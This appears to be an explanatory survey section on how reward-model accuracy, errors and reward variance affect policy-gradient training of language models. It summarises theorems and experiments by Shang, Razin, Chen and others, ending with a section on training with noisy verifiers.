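Errors on rare answers are harmless because an answer's push is proportional to its probability. One might put this down to sampling, since a training step can't learn from an answer it never sees. But Shang and colleagues prove it for exact gradients, where every answer contributes to every step. They compare training on the ground truth with training on a proxy that differs from it only on a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of answers. In $T$ units of time, the probability of $\mathcal{Z}$ can grow by at most a factor of $e^{4T}$ for a tabular policy. While that probability is small, the two gradients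 are nearly equal and the two policies stay close together. They differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers) up to time $T$ if the initial probability of $\mathcal{Z}$ is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the scores.

This condition is very strict. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\Delta=1$, the wrongly scored answers must have a total probability below about one in a million for the guarantee to last one unit of time, and below about $10^{-24}$ for it to last five. The actual effect is usually much milder. For example, a reward model that wrongly ranks E first was disastrous for best-of-N with a thousand samples, but in training E's push is at most 0.002, so its logit hardly moves in the roughly nine units the policy needs to gain 0.3 in ground-truth reward. A much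 longer run could still end with the policy giving E, so this kind of error is harmless only for a limited time.

### The pull of a mediocre answer

The helpful type of error is more surprising. Shang and colleagues demonstrate it with a tabular policy that has five possible answers. The best answer has a ground truth reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, 10% or 15%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 50%. The three bad answers each have a reward of −1 and split the remaining probability equally.

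Take the 5% case. The policy's average ground truth reward is exactly 0, so the advantages are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for each bad one. Training on the ground truth starts like this:

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Push | Change in probability per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.004 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.133 |
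| Bad (each of three) | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.043 |

The average push is 0.135. The best answer's push is positive but below this average, so its probability falls, even though the reward function is perfect and the gradients are exact. The policy comes to give the mediocre answer nearly every time. Nearly all its scores are then 0.8, so the advantages shrink towards zero and training stalls.

Now suppose a faulty reward model scores the mediocre answer at −1, like the bad ones. The average score is −0.9, the best answer is the only one with a positive advantage, and its probability rises from the start. Solving the gradient flow equations numerically gives these times for the policy to reach an average ground truth reward of 0.9:

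| Initial probability of the best answer | Training on the ground truth | Mediocre answer scored at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 140 | 11 |
| 10% | about 1,100 | 13 |
| 5% | about 34,000 | 17 |

In the 5% case, the best answer's probability drops to about 0.02% before recovering. Shang and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, so 34,000 units would be about 340,000 steps. They saw the same stalling when they estimated each gradient from a single sampled answer.

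This is the case mentioned earlier, where the faulty reward model teaches faster than the ground truth despite a lower initial reward variance (0.19 against 0.82).

The error helps only a developer who wants to get past the mediocre level, however. This is the average ground truth reward during the two runs from 5%:

| Time | Training on the ground truth | Mediocre answer scored at −1 |
|---|---|---|
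| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the faulty reward model slightly lowers the ground truth reward because it moves probability away from an answer whose ground truth reward is 0.8. If training is short, the ground truth is clearly the better reward to train on. Whether the error is "beneficial" depends on how long training lasts and how much the last 0.2 of reward matters.

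A mediocre answer is a trap only if it is both common and well above the policy's current average. Being more likely than the best answer isn't enough. In the earlier five-answer example, B is three times as likely as A and slightly better than the policy's average. But A's advantage under the ground truth is about nine times B's, so A gets the bigger push (0.09 against 0.03) and training on the ground truth doesn't stall.

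### What the theorem proves

The general result concerns a tabular policy with one best answer, one mediocre answer and any number of equally bad ones. Let $p$ be the initial probability of the best answer. The target is a ground truth reward within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, with $\epsilon$ small enough that giving the mediocre answer every time falls short of it. When $p$ is small enough, Shang and colleagues prove that

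- training on the ground truth takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$;
- training on a proxy that gives the mediocre answer the lowest score, and is otherwise correct, takes at most a constant times $p^{-1}$.

The proof for the slow case shows that the best answer keeps losing probability until the mediocre answer has all but about $p^{14/13}$ of the total. The length of the gradient is at most a constant times the total probability of the other answers, so the policy then moves extremely slowly and needs a time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ to get away. In the fast case, only the best answer ever has a positive advantage, so its probability grows at a rate at least proportional to its square. This gives a time of order $1/p$, as in the earlier proof that an inaccurate reward model can teach quickly.

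As $p$ shrinks, the ratio of the two bounds grows without limit, so the delay can be arbitrarily long. But the ratio grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, which is about 3 when $p$ is one in a million, before counting the constants, which are unfavourable. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target of 0.9, the slow run takes at least $0.0002\,p^{-14/13}$ and the fast run at most $200/p$. If $p$ is one in ten million, that means at least 7,000 units for the slow run and at most 2 billion for the fast one, which doesn't establish which is slower. The slow run's lower bound exceeds the fast run's upper bound only when $p$ is below about $10^{-78}$.

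The theorem's conditions are also narrow. With these rewards, $p$ must be below about one in a million, and the bad answers must start with between 4% and 8% of the probability. In the demonstration, $p$ is at least 5% and the bad answers start with at least 35%, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

The $p^{-14/13}$ is only a lower bound, and the times in the demonstration grow far faster. When $p$ is very small and there are three equally likely bad answers, the flow equations give an escape time that grows roughly as $p^{-4}$. While the policy is stuck, the total probability of the bad answers falls as $1/t$ and that of the best answer only as $t^{-3/4}$, so the best answer eventually outweighs them, but only after a time of order $p^{-4}$. The theorem shows that mediocre answers can hold up training for arbitrarily long, but the simulation is a better guide to the size of the delay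 in a particular case.

### Bad answers with middling scores

Swapping the two reward functions makes the helpful error harmful. Suppose the answer that the policy gives half the time is bad, with a true value of −1, but the reward model scores it at 0.8. The best answer still has the highest score, unlike in the familiar setup for reward hacking, where a bad answer gets the top score. With enough training, the policy would reach the best answer, but it first settles on the bad one and takes more than 30,000 units to leave it, compared with about 20 when it trains on the ground truth.

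With either error, the reward model is 70% accurate on the ten pairs and gets the same three wrong, those that compare the common answer with the bad ones. Yet one error cuts training time by a factor of about 2,000, while the other multiplies it by well over a thousand. Both reward models also put the best answer first, so a benchmark that only checks whether a verified good answer scores above the alternatives would give both a perfect score. Shang and colleagues use their categories to build a harm-aware version of accuracy, which ignores errors that are unlikely to do harm.

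### When answers resemble each other

Language models share parameters between answers, so learning about one answer can affect others. The analysis so far has ignored this spillover, which can weaken the trap, strengthen it or make it permanent.

Shang and colleagues repeated the 5% demonstration with different feature vectors. They gave the best answer's vector a length of 1.5 and the mediocre answer's a length of 1, and varied the inner product between them. The mediocre answer's push of 0.40, multiplied by the inner product, then adds to the speed of the best answer's logit:

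| Inner product | Own push, best answer | Spillover from the mediocre answer | Total, best answer | Total, mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.06 | 0.11 | −0.42 | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

When the two answers have similar vectors, reinforcing the mediocre one raises the probability of the best one even faster, and in the experiment the policy soon moved on to the best answer. When the vectors are opposed, each step towards the mediocre answer moves the policy away from the best one, and the policy stalled for longer than with perpendicular vectors. For some starting points with opposed vectors, the ground truth reward provably never rises above the mediocre answer's, although some parameters would make the best answer almost certain.

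A sound but unfinished proof may be a mediocre answer that resembles the best one, since a model that learns to write such proofs is closer to finishing them. A vague, inoffensive reply may be the opposite kind, because learning to be vague could make a specific, correct answer less likely. These are guesses about features that nobody has measured.

Similarity can also reverse the categories. If the best and mediocre answers are similar enough, giving the mediocre one a low score also makes the best one less likely, and Shang and colleagues prove that the policy may then never reach the best answer. Their proof requires the proxy to score the mediocre answer below the bad ones, because with equal scores the vectors for the best and mediocre answers would need a larger inner product than their lengths allow. The proof therefore doesn't apply when bad answers already score −1, the lowest possible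 score. Still, it is a reason to be careful about giving low scores to answers that are nearly right.

### Half credit for half-right answers

Developers rarely know which answers are mediocre, but they can easily find out on tasks with checkable requirements. If an answer meets only one of a prompt's two requirements, the developer has to choose whether to give it half the reward or none. Shang and colleagues treat an answer as correct only if it meets both, so half the reward is a middling score for a wrong answer.

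One experiment added the same pair of instructions to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The instructions came from IFBench, a benchmark in which a program can check whether each instruction was followed. One pair told the model to start its response with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Another told it to include exactly 13 numbers and to put every word on a new line. Qwen3-1.7B was then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. The reward was either 0.5 for each instruction followed, or 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

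When the model started out much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the starting probabilities were similar, both rewards tended to work. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

The all-or-nothing reward was less reliable, though, than half credit, which consistently gave a partial result. With the all-or-nothing reward, the Qwen model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the others. Results varied even with a fixed random seed, because GPU computations aren't perfectly repeatable. Each step used 96 answers to each of 16 prompts, or 1,536 in all. If one answer in a thousand follows both instructions, a step contains one or two successes on average. If only one in a hundred thousand does,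 a success occurs about every 65 steps, and whether learning starts depends on luck.

Half credit also worked on some pairs where the model was initially much more likely to follow one instruction than the other. With half credit, Qwen3-1.7B quickly learned to use every standard punctuation mark and include at least seven names from a list. It also quickly learned to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. On such pairs, the all-or-nothing reward sometimes worked too and sometimes failed, often because the model almost never followed both instructions at the start.

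Similarity between answers might explain these exceptions. Half credit creates a trap only if learning the easier instruction makes the model less likely to follow both. If the model could learn to follow each instruction independently, half credit would reward progress on the harder one whether or not the model followed the easier one. Under GRPO, half credit can do harm only before the model always follows the easier instruction, by making fully correct answers too rare to sample. After that, the two reward designs are equivalent because GRPO standardises rewards within each group. When 95 answers earn 0.5 and one earns 1, for example, the standardised advantages are the same as if the 95 had earned 0.

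The experiment supports the idea that a middling score can trap a real language model. It doesn't show how common such traps are, because the researchers tried several pairs of instructions and reported those with representative behaviour. They don't recommend withholding partial credit in general. They cite work by Sun and colleagues in which, when a model almost never gave a fully correct answer at first, starting with partial credit and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

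### Reward shaping and limited learners

Researchers were training agents on deliberately altered rewards long before language models. The practice is called reward shaping, and it usually means paying a learner extra for progress towards a distant goal. The danger is that the learner pursues the extra pay instead of the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards of the wrong form. The safe form uses a potential $\Phi$, a number attached to each situation the learner can be in, and pays

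$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the task discounts future rewards. With $\gamma=1$, a learner that goes round in a circle gains nothing extra, because the differences cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that such payments never change which policy is optimal, and that any other addition might, unless one knows more about the task. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later showed that for some algorithms they have the same effect as better initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The learner gets a head start and the goal stays the same.

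This guarantee leaves almost no room to change a reward model that scores complete answers. If $s$ is the text written so far, $\gamma$ is 1 and a finished answer has a potential of zero, the added rewards over a whole answer sum to $-\Phi$ of the prompt. Every answer to that prompt gets the same amount, and the baseline removes it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends the 1999 result to all the changes in reward that preserve a task's optimal policies. But whether a change preserves the optimal policies is a poor guide to its effect on training. Scoring the mediocre answer at −1 and scoring a bad answer at 0.8 both keep the best answer highest-scoring, yet one speeds up learning and the other slows it. Shang and colleagues make the same point about the stricter requirement that a change preserve the order of all policies. Marking down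 a mediocre answer can help even though it breaks that order, while dividing every reward by a thousand preserves the order but makes plain policy gradient a thousand times slower at the same learning rate.

A second line of work dropped the requirement that the learner's reward match the designer's. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) discussed the correspondence between reward in reinforcement learning and reward processes in animals. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) starts from the finding that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, a designer can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) describes the resulting "optimal reward problem", in which the designer judges behaviour by one reward function and chooses another to build into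 the agent. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* credits Sorg with the underlying distinction between using reward to define the task and using it to guide the agent along the way so that it learns the task faster.

Accuracy measures how well a reward model defines the task. The errors that Shang and colleagues call beneficial, such as scoring a mediocre answer too low, make that definition worse but help policy gradient learn. Policy gradient weights each answer's advantage by its current probability, so it tends to favor decent answers that it already gives, and a low score counteracts this. The same error would only hurt best-of-N sampling, which has to return an answer from each batch even when the mediocre one is the best there.

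## Training experiments that compare reward models of different accuracy

The theorems show that a policy can learn more slowly from a more accurate reward model. Testing whether this happens with real language models requires training the same policy several times, changing only the reward model, and comparing the results. Razin and colleagues ran the most controlled experiments of this kind, to test their own theory.

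### Seven rewards for one policy

The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers from the AlpacaFarm dataset. ArmoRM served as the gold reward model. The experiments used about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback to train reward models and about 8,300 others for reinforcement learning.

Five of the reward models come from the earlier comparison of on-policy and off-policy accuracy. They differ only in the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the initial policy, and ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. The sixth is the perfectly accurate model made by compressing ArmoRM's scores on half of the prompts. For comparison, the researchers trained the policy on ArmoRM itself.

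| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The gold reward has a lower variance than any of the five trained models, but this depends on how the scores are scaled. Razin and colleagues normalised each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. This fixes the total variance at 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which RLOO does not use, because a reward model may score all the answers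 to one prompt higher than those to another. Differences between prompts make up about three-quarters of ArmoRM's variance, but only 37% for the model trained entirely on the policy's own answers.

Nearly all of the compressed model's variance comes from the uncompressed half of the prompts. The average variance on that half must be about 0.22, close to ArmoRM's 0.256. Training with the compressed model is therefore much like training with ArmoRM on only half of the prompts.

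Three RLOO runs trained the policy on each reward, with two answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Each run lasted six epochs, but the training software counts half a pass over the prompts as an epoch, so the policy saw each prompt three times.

The compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than most of the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This lead was temporary, because in longer runs on a proxy the gold reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. At the same level of gold reward, a policy trained on a perfectly accurate reward had also changed much less from the initial policy, as measured by KL divergence, than one trained on a less accurate reward.

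### What the correlations rest on

Razin and colleagues then calculated how well each property of a reward model predicted the gains after one epoch. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their rankings.

| Property | Proxy reward gain, Pearson | Gold reward gain, Pearson | Gold reward gain, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
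| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.714 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.762 | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.933 | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 | 0.828 |

The last row averages the reward variance with the mean of the two accuracies. Its high correlation with the gold gain fits the idea that a good teacher needs both high reward variance and high accuracy. But averaging two different quantities is an arbitrary way to combine them, and the result could easily fit six points by luck.

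Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is bad for training, although the table suggests this when taken at face value. They note that the relationship can vary with the reward models one includes, and that their set contains a compressed model built to be accurate but to make training slow. Including that model reduces the rank correlation between on-policy accuracy and proxy gain from 1 to 0.143. Among the five ordinary reward models, reward variance and on-policy accuracy both give the same ranking as proxy gain. The two have a correlation of 0.999, so one can't tell from the experiment which of them matters.

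The paper plots the gold gains without listing their values, but only one ranking of the six models fits all the rank correlations it reports. After one epoch, the model with 50% on-policy pairs was the best teacher, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, and then the compressed model. The model with no on-policy pairs came last, although it had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five trained models.

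### Repeating the experiment

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with Pythia-1B. One version fine-tuned the policy on UltraFeedback instead of AlpacaFarm, another used a different gold reward model (GRM-Gemma-2-2B), and a third divided each reward model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt. In the table below, the two Pearson columns come from the paper and cover all six reward models. The last three columns are based on rankings of the gold gains, which were reconstructed in the same way for each version.

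| Experiment | Pearson, variance | Pearson, variance and accuracy | Place of compressed model | Rank correlation, variance (five trained models) | Rank correlation, on-policy accuracy (five trained models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | 0.940 | 5th of 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.892 | 5th | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.286 | 5th | −0.2 | 0.9 |
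| Different gold reward model | 0.391 | 0.732 | 3rd | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Different normalisation | 0.279 | 0.808 | 3rd | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The correlation of 0.834 between variance and gold gain is by far the highest of the five. In the version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, the trained models all had similar variances (0.685 to 0.755). Razin and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers being more like the dataset's, which made the two kinds of training pair less different. Variances this similar could hardly predict much, but on-policy accuracy still ranked the five models almost perfectly.

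Among ordinarily trained reward models, on-policy accuracy predicted the early gain at least as well as variance in every version. These rankings cover only five models and ignore the size of the differences, some of which may be noise. Still, they give little reason to think that variance is the better predictor when nobody has compressed the scores.

The compressed model was never the best teacher, despite its perfect accuracy, and four less accurate models beat it in three of the five versions, which supports the theorem's central claim. But the model trained without on-policy pairs came last in every version, even though it always had the highest accuracy of the five trained models on UltraFeedback's off-policy answers. For someone choosing between ordinary reward models, this seems a more serious warning than how slowly a policy learns from an artificially compressed one.

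The two Pythia-1B versions that differ only in normalisation also show how much the scale matters. Dividing rewards by their spread within prompts moved the compressed model from fifth place to third. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes that a wider spread within prompts acts like a higher learning rate under RLOO, which doesn't normalise advantages. To correct for this, the researchers repeated some runs with a separate scale for each reward model. The effect is probably smaller with Adam.

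### Four public reward models and six policies

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train six policies with each of the four public reward models from the GRPO runs described earlier. The reward models' RewardBench scores were 90.9 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B), 88.4 (GRM-Gemma-2-2B), 74.5 (RM-Tulu-V2-8B) and 65.4 (RM-Gemma-2B). Each run made one pass over the prompts. Razin and colleagues had fine-tuned four of the policies on UltraFeedback themselves, and the other two were Meta's instruction-tuned Llama models.

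The gold gains below are averages over three runs, with standard deviations. A gain of 1 equals one standard deviation of ArmoRM's scores for the initial policy's answers.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 ± 0.004 | 0.176 ± 0.006 | 0.173 ± 0.009 | 0.108 ± 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 ± 0.011 | 0.140 ± 0.005 | 0.131 ± 0.007 | 0.094 ± 0.008 |
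| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 ± 0.006 | 0.280 ± 0.003 | 0.320 ± 0.014 | 0.274 ± 0.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 ± 0.011 | 0.248 ± 0.006 | 0.248 ± 0.003 | 0.243 ± 0.006 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 ± 0.007 | 0.105 ± 0.003 | 0.097 ± 0.004 | 0.101 ± 0.003 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 ± 0.007 | 0.096 ± 0.007 | 0.091 ± 0.004 | 0.094 ± 0.007 |

The best teacher depends on the policy, as the theory predicts. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best for Pythia-2.8B but only third best for Pythia-1B, a smaller model from the same family. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B, despite scoring 16 points below the top reward model on RewardBench. Some of these differences may not be stable, though. RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B when GRPO replaced RLOO, and the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are too close to show which reward model was best.

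RewardBench scores predicted training results better here than one might expect from the theory. The reward model with the highest score produced the largest average gain for four of the six policies, and the one with the lowest score never produced the largest gain.

Malik and colleagues suggest that the results of RLHF also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. All four Llama policies gained most from a reward model built on Llama. But two of the four reward models were built on Llama, so this could be a coincidence.

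Variance alone was a poor guide. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its own proxy reward rose the most every time. But it produced the smallest gold gain for four policies and was never the best. The results for Pythia-2.8B show why:

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain per unit of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
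| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.58 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.419 | 72.0% | 0.331 | 0.140 | 0.42 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.384 | 0.131 | 0.34 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.540 | 64.3% | 0.583 | 0.094 | 0.16 |

RM-Gemma-2B's proxy reward rose twice as much as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's, but each unit of that increase brought only about a quarter as much gold reward. RM-Gemma-2B's low accuracy is a plausible reason. But accuracy can't explain every result in the table, because RM-Tulu-V2-8B was slightly more accurate than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on this policy's answers and produced a smaller gain.

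Across the four reward models, on-policy accuracy has a positive rank correlation with gold gain for all six policies, while variance has a zero or negative rank correlation with it. Much of this comes from RM-Gemma-2B, which was the least accurate for every policy. The other three were within three percentage points of each other for each policy, so this experiment can't show whether small differences in accuracy matter.

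The four reward models also have similar variances. For any one policy, the highest variance is at most 1.4 times the lowest, whereas in the first Pythia-2.8B experiment it was almost six times the lowest. Low variance may be a serious problem when it occurs, but these four popular models don't seem to differ enough in variance for it to determine which one trains the best policy.

### The accuracy paradox

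In an earlier paper, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that language models learned best from reward models of moderate accuracy. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions from the QA-FEEDBACK dataset. Separate reward models judged the answers' relevance, factuality and completeness. All the reward models were based on Longformer, a model designed for long texts.

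The reward models were trained for different numbers of steps to vary their accuracy. The policies were then trained with PPO, and a run was stopped if the KL divergence passed a threshold. Three other reward models judged the results.

| Quality | Reward model training steps | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
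| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues found the best results at moderate accuracy and an intermediate amount of training for all three qualities and all three sizes of T5. This doesn't show that high accuracy caused the worse results. Accuracy varied along with training length, so the cause could be anything else that changes as a reward model trains, such as how often it rates an answer as good. A reward model can learn almost nothing in two steps, so the lowest factuality accuracy, 64%, is probably what it would get by always predicting the more common label.

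Another weakness is that the judges were wrong on 22% to 30% of test items, which made them barely more accurate than the best reward models they were meant to check. People would not necessarily have preferred the policies that the judges favoured. These errors make the finding less certain but don't explain it, since a judge that shared the mistakes of the most accurate reward models should have favoured the policies trained with those models.

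Chance could also produce the same pattern. The paper plots its results as three-dimensional surfaces without error bars, and its settings list a single random seed. If ten reward models were equally good teachers and their results differed only by luck, the most accurate would come first only 10% of the time, and the winner would usually have middling accuracy. Repeated runs could rule out chance.

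### Overfitting or variance?

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, arguing that an overly accurate reward model makes the policy generalise less well. But they measured accuracy on test data, where a reward model that had only memorised its training examples would do badly. A better version of the argument is that longer training improved the reward models' judgement of the dataset's answers but not of the policy's own. The reward model without on-policy pairs in the Pythia experiments had this combination, and it was the worst teacher. Chen and colleagues leave testing on unfamiliar answers to future work, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

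The variance explanation fits only part of the paper's data. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best teacher gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable ones for factuality. The paper's analysis describes the best teacher's factuality rewards as more varied, which contradicts the result it reports. The plots also seem to show how much rewards varied over the whole of training, which can include differences between prompts that reward variance leaves out.

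The rewards for relevance and factuality had fixed sizes, too. For relevance, a positive judgement earned 0.3 and a negative one −0.3, however confident the reward model was. The variance of a single judgement is then 0.09 if half of the judgements are positive, but only about 0.017 if 95% are. A reward model that gave nearly all positive judgements would therefore provide a weak signal, although PPO was set to rescale the rewards in each batch, which would offset some of this. For these two qualities, the variance explanation depends on how evenly the reward model's judgements were split between positive and negative, which the paper doesn't report.

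The study is weak evidence that moderate accuracy is better in itself, and the Pythia experiments don't support that idea either. Among the trained reward models in those experiments, the best teacher after one epoch was always one of the three with the highest on-policy accuracy.

### Later tests and larger models

The closest follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, comes from the same group as the Pythia experiments. Shang and colleagues trained each of four policies with 13 reward models. The policies had 1 to 3 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They chose reward models with a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2 and averaged three RLOO runs for every combination. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

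Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a misordering as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the gains better, though its correlations were still weak, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the best available gain. Weighting each test example by how likely the policy was to produce its answers gave no consistent improvement. The results were similar with another gold reward model, another set of prompts, and a GPT model as the judge.

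This is better evidence about ordinary reward models than the original six provide, because it covers 13 reward models and has no artificially compressed one in the main comparison. It shows that accuracy on a fixed set of answers only weakly predicts training results, even when measured on the training prompts. It is weaker evidence about on-policy accuracy, because the test answers came from the dataset instead of from each policy.

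Yang and colleagues ran the only independent test in almost the same setting, and their three-level scores made GRPO faster. Their method also lowers the measured accuracy of the scores, because ties between unequal answers count as errors. Sorting eight answers into at most three levels leaves at least 7 of the 28 pairs tied. If no two answers were equally good, even a perfectly accurate reward model would therefore fall to 75% accuracy or below within the group.

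*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Across the models it tested, the accuracy of the final choice correlated only weakly with the results of RLHF (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). A stricter score that also measures the quality of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. On one benchmark, nearly all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that a low correlation would be likely even if accuracy mattered a great deal.

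Most of this evidence comes from small policies. The largest policy that Razin and colleagues trained had about 3 billion parameters, and their stated maximum of 8 billion refers to a reward model. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with 17 reward models and found that accuracy predicted the results well on one benchmark and hardly at all on another. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of a perfectly accurate but compressed reward model at that size. A larger policy may give good answers more often from the start, which would change both the reward variance and the on-policy accuracy of any given reward model, so the rankings from the Pythia experiments may not hold for larger policies.

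## Random errors, exploitable errors and long training

In the Pythia experiments, a policy could gain gold reward faster from a less accurate reward model at first, but those gains levelled off sooner. Inaccuracy therefore tends to do more harm the longer training lasts, and the harm also depends on the kind of error. A policy has no pattern to learn from random errors, but if a reward model always overrates answers with a certain feature, training makes that feature more common.

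Random errors are easiest to study on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. On these tasks, a *verifier*, which may be a simple program or another language model, replaces the reward model and marks each answer correct (1) or wrong (0). An experimenter can start with a nearly perfect verifier and add random errors at whatever rate they choose.

### How random errors weaken the signal

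A verifier's false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. If $r$ is the true mark and $\tilde r$ the verifier's, both cases fit one formula:

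$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r.$$

Every answer's expected reward includes the constant $\rho^+$, which the baseline removes, leaving the true reward multiplied by $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, the expected gradient points in the right direction but is 60% as large as it would be without errors. If the two rates add up to one, the expected gradient is zero, and if they add up to more than one, it points in the wrong direction.

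$J$ is also related to accuracy on pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. The verifier orders such a pair correctly with probability $(1-\rho^+)(1-\rho^-)$, reverses it with probability $\rho^+\rho^-$, and otherwise gives both answers the same mark. $J$ is the first probability minus the second. In the example, the verifier orders 63% of pairs correctly, reverses 3% and ties 34%. Its accuracy is only 63%, but most of its errors are ties, and only reversals push the policy the wrong way.

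Reward variance can be misleading when a verifier makes random errors, because they add variance that has nothing to do with quality. If a policy answers correctly 10% of the time, a perfect verifier gives a reward variance of 0.09. A verifier that randomly rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones raises the variance to 0.19 but cuts the expected signal to 60% of what a perfect verifier gives. Under GRPO, only about 41% remains, because the signal is also divided by the larger standard deviation.

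Random errors also make each gradient estimate noisier, though the noise averages out over many samples. If half of the policy's answers are correct and both error rates are 20%, a step needs about $1/J^2$, or 2.8, times as many samples as it would with error-free rewards to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. If both error rates are 40%, it needs 25 times as many.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

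Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO to write short Python programs. The 374 training problems came from MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, after the researchers had corrupted some of the results. They measured progress on 90 other problems with uncorrupted results. The untrained model scored 0.487, and training runs without corruption peaked at 0.900 on average.

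One experiment varied the two error rates separately. The table gives the peak score for nine of its 25 settings.

| False-negative rate | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

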